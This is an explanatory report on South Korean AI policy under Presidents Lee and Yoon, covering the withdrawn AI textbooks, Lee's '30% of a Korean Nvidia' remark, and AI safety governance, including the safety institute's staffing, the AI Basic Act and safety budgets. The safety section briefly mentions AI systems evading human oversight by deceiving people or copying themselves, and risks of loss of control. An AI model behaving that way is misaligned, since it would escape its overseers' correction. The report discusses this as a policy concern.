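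Lee promised during his campaign to rescind the AI textbook policy. On 4 August 2025, two months after he took office, the Assembly passed an updated version of the bill, which took effect ten days later. The law limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, and classes "learning support software using intelligent information technology" as teaching material, according to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi Jeong-yoon, 2025).

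The label matters because the government provides textbooks free across the country, whereas each school must buy teaching material from its own budget, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Industry Invested Hundreds of Billions*. In March 2025, 32% of the country's 11,932 schools had adopted an AI textbook in at least one subject. Figures compiled by Kang Kyung-sook, a legislator who opposed the programme, put adoption at 37% in the first semester and 19% in the second, when 2,095 schools signed up. The two first-semester figures differ, but by either one the number of schools fell by close to half.

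### What happened in the classrooms

The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, found that even at schools that had chosen the textbooks, on average only 8.1% of pupils used them on more than ten days between March and the end of May 2025. About 60% never logged in, and that share was 72.8% among first-year high school pupils taking English.

The Board also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at these schools, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. It found that 85.5% of the teachers had never used the textbooks or had given up on them. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that the software was little more than a digital copy of the paper textbook.

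These figures are strong evidence that the roll-out failed, but much weaker evidence about whether the software can teach, since so few pupils used it for long. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* described the ministry's plan for an evaluation comparing groups of pupils, but one semester of such light use could not have produced much evidence. The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. A high school student on Jeju Island told Rest of World that technical problems delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, found that the textbooks saved time and helped struggling pupils.

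Kim Cha-myung nevertheless thought the programme failed because the government rushed it, and the auditors' findings support this view. The ministry made the decision in seven internal meetings, without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks. It invited publishers to submit products in August 2023 but didn't supply key technical specifications until December, so publishers had to redesign their systems. It also launched the textbooks without a trial. Kang calculated that a printed textbook takes 33 months to develop, review and prepare, while the AI textbooks took 18, and that the review was cut from nine months to three.

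Parents and teachers had other objections. In November 2024 a teachers' union and civic groups sued the education minister for abuse of authority, partly over missing safeguards for pupils' data. Jang Ha-na of Political Mamas, one of the groups, said more screen time weakens children's reading and communication. Kim Jong-hee replied that children are already hooked on their devices, but that is a weak reason to give them another one.

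The ministry's guidelines required encryption of pupils' information and banned its use for other purposes, and the publishers said they had stored no personal data. But software that adapts to a pupil needs some record of that pupil's work, so parents had good reason to ask who kept the record and for how long.

The evidence supported stopping the compulsory roll-out, which the interim government had already done. It gave less support to withdrawing funding from schools that wanted to continue, because a funded trial in those schools could have shown whether the textbooks worked. The best argument for the law was cost. The ministry expected subscription fees to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, or about 2.8 trillion over the four years. It planned to charge the fees to regional education offices, which it had not consulted.

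### Who bears the loss

According to Rest of World, the government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won on the programme, including equipment and teacher training, and publishers had invested about 800 billion won. The publishers had reason to feel misled, because the ministry had told them in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt the textbooks.

Several publishers sued in April 2025, while the interim government was still in power, so their case concerned the switch to school choice, not Lee's law. On 23 July 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the suit by Chunjae and YBM without ruling on its merits (김, *'AI 교과서 축소' 반발 발행사들, 교육부 상대 행정소송 1심 각하*, 2026). The publishers said they were considering an appeal (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). Three weeks later the same court dismissed a separate suit by Chunjae over the fees the ministry set, Newspim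 reported. These rulings do not settle whether the ministry treated the publishers fairly.

Chunjae, YBM and other companies have since cut developers and other staff, the Electronic Times reported in November 2026. In the first three quarters of the year, Visang Education cut its research spending by 37% and i-Scream Media by 66%. Sales and operating profits rose at both companies, so they probably cut research because they no longer trust the market, rather than because they ran out of money. The newspaper found no new government policy to support education technology. The ministry's last plan for the industry dates from September 2023, under Yoon.

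### AI as a school subject

Lee's government still wants AI in schools, but it has put more effort into teaching pupils about AI than into teaching other subjects with it. In August 2026 the education ministry announced textbooks for 16 AI courses, six for elementary schools, two for middle schools and eight for high schools. The courses range from AI and ethics for young children to linear algebra for AI. Until now, teachers of such courses have often had to write their own material every semester.

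The ministry has avoided several of the mistakes the auditors criticised. Practising teachers are writing the books, schools will try them out in the first half of 2027, and regular use begins in March 2028. Schools can decide whether to adopt them. The books will cover basic concepts, and separate booklets or web pages, which are easier to update, will cover current technology. Even so, pupils who started high school in March 2025 will have left before regular use begins.

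Lee still supports AI as a teaching aid. In his San Francisco speech, he listed education among the services that "AI for All" is to cover. The government could therefore offer pupils AI help outside the textbook system.

### Thirty percent of a Korean Nvidia

Lee made his best-known remark about sharing AI's gains on 2 March 2025, while he was still opposition leader, on a YouTube programme by his party's think tank. He was talking with AI experts, including Ha Jung-woo, his future AI secretary. Lee said that AI would raise productivity enormously and that everyone could benefit if the public sector held part of the gains. He argued that the country needed to invest in AI and that a national fund or the state could hold a share, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges*. If South Korea had a company like Nvidia, he said, with 70% in private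 hands and 30% shared among citizens, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes.

Lee was therefore describing a return on public investment in a company that did not yet exist, not proposing to take shares from Samsung or Naver. He had been advocating tax cuts for months, and the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung's Tax Cut Policies Falter Amid Lack of Concrete Plans* (2025) reported that political observers saw the remark as a sign that his party was struggling to replace the lost revenue.

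The sums show how little tax such a stake could replace. Suppose the company earns 100 trillion won a year after tax and pays out a fifth of that as dividends:

- Total dividends: 100 trillion × 20% = 20 trillion won
- The public's 30% share: 20 trillion × 30% = 6 trillion won
- Per person, for 50 million people: 120,000 won a year (about $90)

South Korea collected 336.5 trillion won in national taxes in 2024, so income from the stake would replace less than 2% of that. Even if the company paid out its entire profit, each person would get only 600,000 won.

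Real technology companies often pay much less in dividends. Nvidia's annual dividend was 0.03% of its share price in March 2025, according to Ahn Sung-mi (2025) in *K-Nvidia*. At the $3 trillion valuation that Lee's critics were using, 30% of Nvidia would have paid each South Korean about $5 a year, though the stake itself would have been worth about $18,000 a person. Most of the gain from owning such a company comes from its rising share price, and a public fund can spend that gain only by selling shares, which reduces its ownership of the company.

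### The critics and Lee's reply

Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party legislator and former computer entrepreneur, called the idea ignorant. He pointed out that Nvidia began by making graphics chips and that nobody could have known then what it would become. He valued a third of Nvidia at 1,450 trillion won, more than the whole National Pension Service. He argued in the Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo on Lee Jae-myung's remarks* that the state could neither seize such a stake in a market economy nor borrow enough to buy it.

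The point about cost applies only to a company that has already succeeded, because early stakes are cheap. Taiwan's government held 48% of the chipmaker TSMC after investing $100 million in 1987. Ahn's point about picking winners is harder to answer. A state that invests early has to back many companies, and the calculation above leaves out the money taxpayers lose on those that fail.

Lee Jun-seok, the leader of a small conservative party, raised the problem of dilution. Growing companies issue new shares to raise money, which reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. Jensen Huang's share of Nvidia fell from 20% to 3.5% this way, and Taiwan's government now holds about 6.4% of TSMC. To keep 30%, the South Korean state would have to buy 30% of every new issue. Lee Jun-seok also asked why any company would choose a country whose government wanted 30% of its shares on top of corporate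 tax.

Other critics worried about state control. Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, compared the plan to nationalisation by South American dictatorships. He exaggerated, since private investors would hold 70%, but a 30% shareholder can still have a lot of influence. The state sold its last shares in the steelmaker Posco in 2000 but, according to Ahn Sung-mi, still exerts influence through the National Pension Service, Posco's largest shareholder.

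Lee replied on 5 March that TSMC had also started with a large state stake. He said private companies could not finance AI alone when 100,000 GPUs cost about 5 trillion won, so the whole nation could invest through a sovereign or national fund and share the results. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung, Criticizing the Ruling Party's 'K-NVIDIA' Remarks* (2025) also reports that he called his critics ignorant and challenged them to a debate. In April, Ahn Cheol-soo complained that Lee had avoided it. Lee made a reasonable case for public investment, but he did not explain who would cover the losses or why the public share should be 30%.

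Politicians in Yoon's party wanted the state to build power grids, buy GPUs and loosen regulation, then leave companies to grow on their own. Their presidential candidate, Kim Moon-soo, also called for private companies to lead. Under that approach, the public would benefit from AI through jobs, services and taxes but would own no shares in the companies.

### What became of the idea in office

On 6 March 2025 Lee's party proposed a 50-trillion-won fund for strategic industries, with money from the public, companies, the government and pension funds. The fund would let people invest their savings but would not give every citizen a share, so people without savings would get nothing. The later National Growth Fund is three times as large, and its state-guaranteed bonds leave taxpayers with part of the risk whether or not they invest.

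The state's planned stake in the frontier model project is closer to what Lee described, but any profits would reach citizens only if the government spent them on the public.

By the 2025 election, Lee was putting less emphasis on handing out money. His pledge booklet left out the basic income he had campaigned on in the previous presidential election, although it still promised to guarantee every citizen's basic needs, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI, Growth* (2025). The AI Universal Basic Society likewise focuses on access to services such as education and healthcare, and Lee's description of it in San Francisco included no shares or cash payments.

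In that July 2026 speech, Lee also said South Korea was "actively deliberating on a new model of distribution". He added that no country had a complete answer yet, and he did not specify any payment, tax or ownership rule.

Neither the 30% remark nor the San Francisco speech has legal force. The AI Universal Basic Society has slightly more standing because it is in the government's action plan, but the plan does not entitle any citizen to a payment. The textbook law is binding, and so is the 2027 budget, which funds "AI for All" and the Future Response Fund.

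So far, taxes have shared the gains from AI far more than public ownership has. The increase in tax revenue the government expects for 2027, mostly from chips, is more than thirty times what the 30% stake in the example above would pay.

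## Did AI safety policy change between the two presidents?

Lee kept Yoon's AI safety institute, its director and the AI Basic Act, so the framework of safety policy hardly changed when he took office. Safety spending has risen under Lee, but spending on models and computing has risen far faster, shifting the balance toward growth. The institute has only six people who test AI models, and developers do not have to show it a model before release.

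### What South Korea signed up to in 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first summit at Bletchley Park. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They supported creating and linking national safety institutes, making rules proportionate to risk, and narrowing the digital divide. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* reports that Yoon's office presented this wider agenda as an advance on Bletchley, which had concentrated on safety.

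At the same summit, 16 companies, including Samsung Electronics and Naver, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The promise is strong but voluntary. Each company sets its own limits, and no outside body enforces them.

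Yoon told the summit that AI safety was needed to protect society's well-being and democracy. When he launched his AI committee that September, he said that problems arising from fake news, deepfakes and the digital divide threatened liberal democracy, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. All of these are harms that people cause with AI or that result from unequal access to it.

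His government had already endorsed a broader list. On the summit's second day, ministers from South Korea, 26 other countries and the European Union issued a statement that also covered AI systems able to evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

### A small institute with the same director

Yoon announced the Korea AI Safety Institute in his summit speech. In November 2024 the science ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, an information security professor at Seoul Women's University, to run it until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). The institute opened on 27 November, six days before Yoon declared martial law. Almost all of its work has therefore taken place under the interim government and Lee.

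The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research body. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Britain's institute already had about 130 staff. Kim, the director, promised that the new body would work with companies and not regulate them, and 24 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium around it. The institute set out to study risks including loss of control, with autonomous replication and superintelligence as examples.

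The institute has three sections, for policy and international work, for evaluation, and for research, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*. In a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim listed what it had done in its first two years:

- It tested the models in the government's contest to build a Korean foundation model.
- It helped assess AI systems for the internet company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they went into use.
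- It worked with a research body in Singapore on how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

Kim did not say how the Korean models scored, so the list shows that the institute can run such tests but not whether the models are safe. Testing in Korean is still useful because the same model can behave more safely in one language than in another. The institute has also been preparing a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, with 26 cases from South Korea, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). Since 12 November 2026, 80 members of the public have been reporting AI errors and dangers to the institute.

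The evaluation section, which does the testing, has only seven people, one of whom works on law and standards, according to figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a legislator from Lee Jae-myung's party, obtained from the ministry and the institute. The table uses his figures, as reported by 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

| Country | Evaluation staff | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
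| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 6 | Not given | 8.9 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | More than 80 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23 |
| United Kingdom | More than 100 technical staff | Not given | About 122 |

The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compares South Korea's six AI safety evaluation staff with 200 in Britain. The 200 is the British institute's whole staff, so the comparison overstates the gap. More than 100 of them are technical staff, which still gives Britain at least 16 times as many people for this work.

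South Korea has more than a third of the American budget but fewer than a fifth as many evaluators. If the two countries' figures are comparable, money is only part of the problem. Lee Jeong-heon blames the institute's place inside ETRI, which he says makes it harder to hire specialists and to test independently. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over its staff.

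The institute is also short of computing power. It uses five GPU servers, two of them rented, and Lee Jeong-heon's office doubts that these are enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. The institute's whole 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won would buy about 23 of the 10,000 Nvidia GPUs that the government wants for its frontier model.

The problem Kim put first is access to models, which more staff and servers would not solve. He told ZDNet Korea that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that South Korea needs both diplomacy and domestic rules to secure access before release. The institute supplies evidence, and companies and ministries decide what to do with it. It cannot license a model or stop its release.

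### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes out of 264, with support from both main parties. Lee's government wrote the enforcement decree, which fills in the details, and put the law into force on 22 January 2026. The law's duties depend on the kind of AI.

| AI system | Main duties of the company |
| --- | --- |
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label what it produces, with clear labels on deepfakes |
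| High-impact AI, used for example in hiring, lending, medical devices or transport | Manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, and keep human oversight and records |
| AI trained with computing power above a threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister |

The last row is the closest the law comes to the dangers that ministers described in Seoul, but it applies to very few models. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations in training, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's model with 405 billion parameters learned from about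 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is less than 40% of the threshold. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no existing model met it. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation.

The government's own frontier project could produce the first Korean model to reach the safety-reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations. If each of its 10,000 GPUs sustained two quadrillion calculations a second, a training run would reach that total in about two months. The science ministry would then receive safety reports on a model that it had paid for and in which the state held a stake. That conflict of interest is a good reason to have an independent institute, whichever party is in power.

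The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $23,000), less than a researcher at a large AI developer earns in a month at the pay levels the ministry reported in 2025. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but one that skips its risk assessment can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to fix this.

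Start-ups nevertheless objected that the law was vague and that they would have to comply before competitors in most other countries faced similar rules. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, an industry support group, 98% of the 101 AI start-ups that answered had no proper compliance system. Most were probably more worried about the cost of working out whether the law covered them than about the fine. The grace period partly addresses that complaint.

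Civil society groups thought the law was too weak. They pointed out that, unlike the European law, it bans no uses of AI, and that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks or employers that run AI systems. A job applicant rejected by such a system has less protection. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the applicant usually has the most to lose and knows the least about how the system works.

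Neither side's complaint points to a very clear difference between Lee and Yoon. Yoon's government also wanted a law that would promote the industry, and Lee's party voted for the low fines. Lee's government chose the high computing threshold and the grace period, both of which favoured developers.

### What Lee has said about AI's dangers

Lee gave his most direct warning about AI on 24 September 2025, when he chaired a UN Security Council debate on the technology. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who compares today's AI to a tiger cub. Lee said the cub could grow into a beast that devours us or into the lovable tiger of the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He also warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries with and without the technology, and called for international rules on responsible use.

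Lee's comparison of AI to a tiger goes further than anything in Yoon's two main speeches of 2024, because a tiger can grow beyond its owner's control. But Lee proposed no specific way to keep control, such as tests that a model must pass before release. Neither president has made loss of human control a central concern of his AI policy.

Lee soon returned to growth and fairness. In autumn 2025, Asia-Pacific leaders meeting in Gyeongju adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 that deals mostly with innovation, skills and infrastructure. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Lee called for all countries to share AI's benefits, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026).

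In his San Francisco speech the following month, Lee promised "responsible and human-centered" AI and offered to share South Korea's experience with the AI Basic Act. The only serious harm from AI he named was that people could be left out of its benefits. He may have omitted other dangers because he was speaking to business leaders whose investment he wanted. But the speech was also his fullest statement of AI policy to a foreign audience that year, and he had room to discuss them.

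Lee's statements in October 2026 varied with the occasion. In a speech that an aide read to a health summit in Seoul, he called for responsible use of AI to narrow gaps in medical care, and the summit adopted a declaration on safe AI in health care, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says AI should be used to bridge health care gaps worldwide* (2026). The next day, in a message to a business forum, he described an all-out contest between nations and promised to concentrate every policy tool on the three megaprojects. 문 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026] 李 대통령 "AI 글로벌 총력전…실효적 전략 수립해야"*, printed the whole message, which does not mention risk. A short conference greeting is weak evidence of what a president believes, but it shows which theme his office chooses first.

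Lee has kept South Korea in the international AI safety work that began under Yoon, including the ten-member network of safety institutes formed in November 2024. The agreements are voluntary. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether South Korea was one of them.

### Does Lee put growth before safety?

Bae Kyung-hoon, Lee's science minister, rejected calls to slow down in September 2026. He argued that a leading country can moderate its pace, but one that is catching up and trying to create new markets faces a different choice. He wanted to speed up research and industry while having effective safeguards, as 박 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. His case against slowing down is reasonable, because a South Korean pause would do little to slow the American and Chinese companies at the frontier.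 But it doesn't justify delaying safeguards. South Koreans already use foreign models, so the country needs people who can test them, whether or not it builds a rival.

The ministry's 2027 AI budget proposal would give far more to development than to safety. Models, computing and data would get 6.15 trillion won, while safety and trust, including model tests, work against deepfakes and ethics assessments, would get 27.4 billion won, or 0.3% of the total. Lee Ju-hee, a legislator from President Lee's party, obtained the figures, which 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

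In 2023 the ministry classed no spending as safety and trust. The first such money came in 2024, under Yoon, when spending on performance and infrastructure was 36 times as large. In the 2027 proposal it is 224 times as large. The growth rates in 박's report imply that the ratio was already about 141 in 2026:

- Performance and infrastructure in 2026: 6,149 billion ÷ 2.16 ≈ 2,847 billion won
- Safety and trust in 2026: 27.4 billion ÷ 1.36 ≈ 20.1 billion won
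- Ratio: 2,847 ÷ 20.1 ≈ 141

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lee. GPUs are expensive, while most safety research money goes to staff, so there is little reason to expect spending on the two to grow at the same rate. The 3.85 trillion won for new GPUs is well over half of the performance and infrastructure money in 2027, and without it the ratio would be about 84. According to 서, the ministry also plans to develop AI that detects and blocks hacking, and it probably counts this spending elsewhere. Safety spending would rise by a substantial 36% in a year.

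Even so, the charge is largely right about money. At Yoon's 2024 ratio, safety would get about 171 billion won in 2027, more than six times the proposed amount. A much smaller increase would still make a difference. Doubling the institute's budget would cost 8.9 billion won, less than 0.1% of the ministry's planned AI spending. Chip taxes are bringing in enough revenue that the government could afford more evaluators, but it has chosen not to fund them. The charge is weaker on the law, because Lee's government put into force rules that start-ups wanted to delay. It is also weaker as a contrast with Yoon, who left behind an institute with eight borrowed staff.

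Criticism from two legislators in Lee's own party is harder to attribute to partisanship than criticism from the opposition. When Lee Ju-hee asked on 6 October whether the government was pressing only the accelerator on AI, the ministry promised safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). 김's *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (2026) reports that the ministry had announced a week earlier that it was preparing a master plan for AI safety with about 25 people from Korean and foreign AI companies, public bodies and research. Kim Myung-joo has already told the government that the institute needs guaranteed access to models before release and a test facility cut off from outside networks, where a dangerous model can fail without harming anyone.
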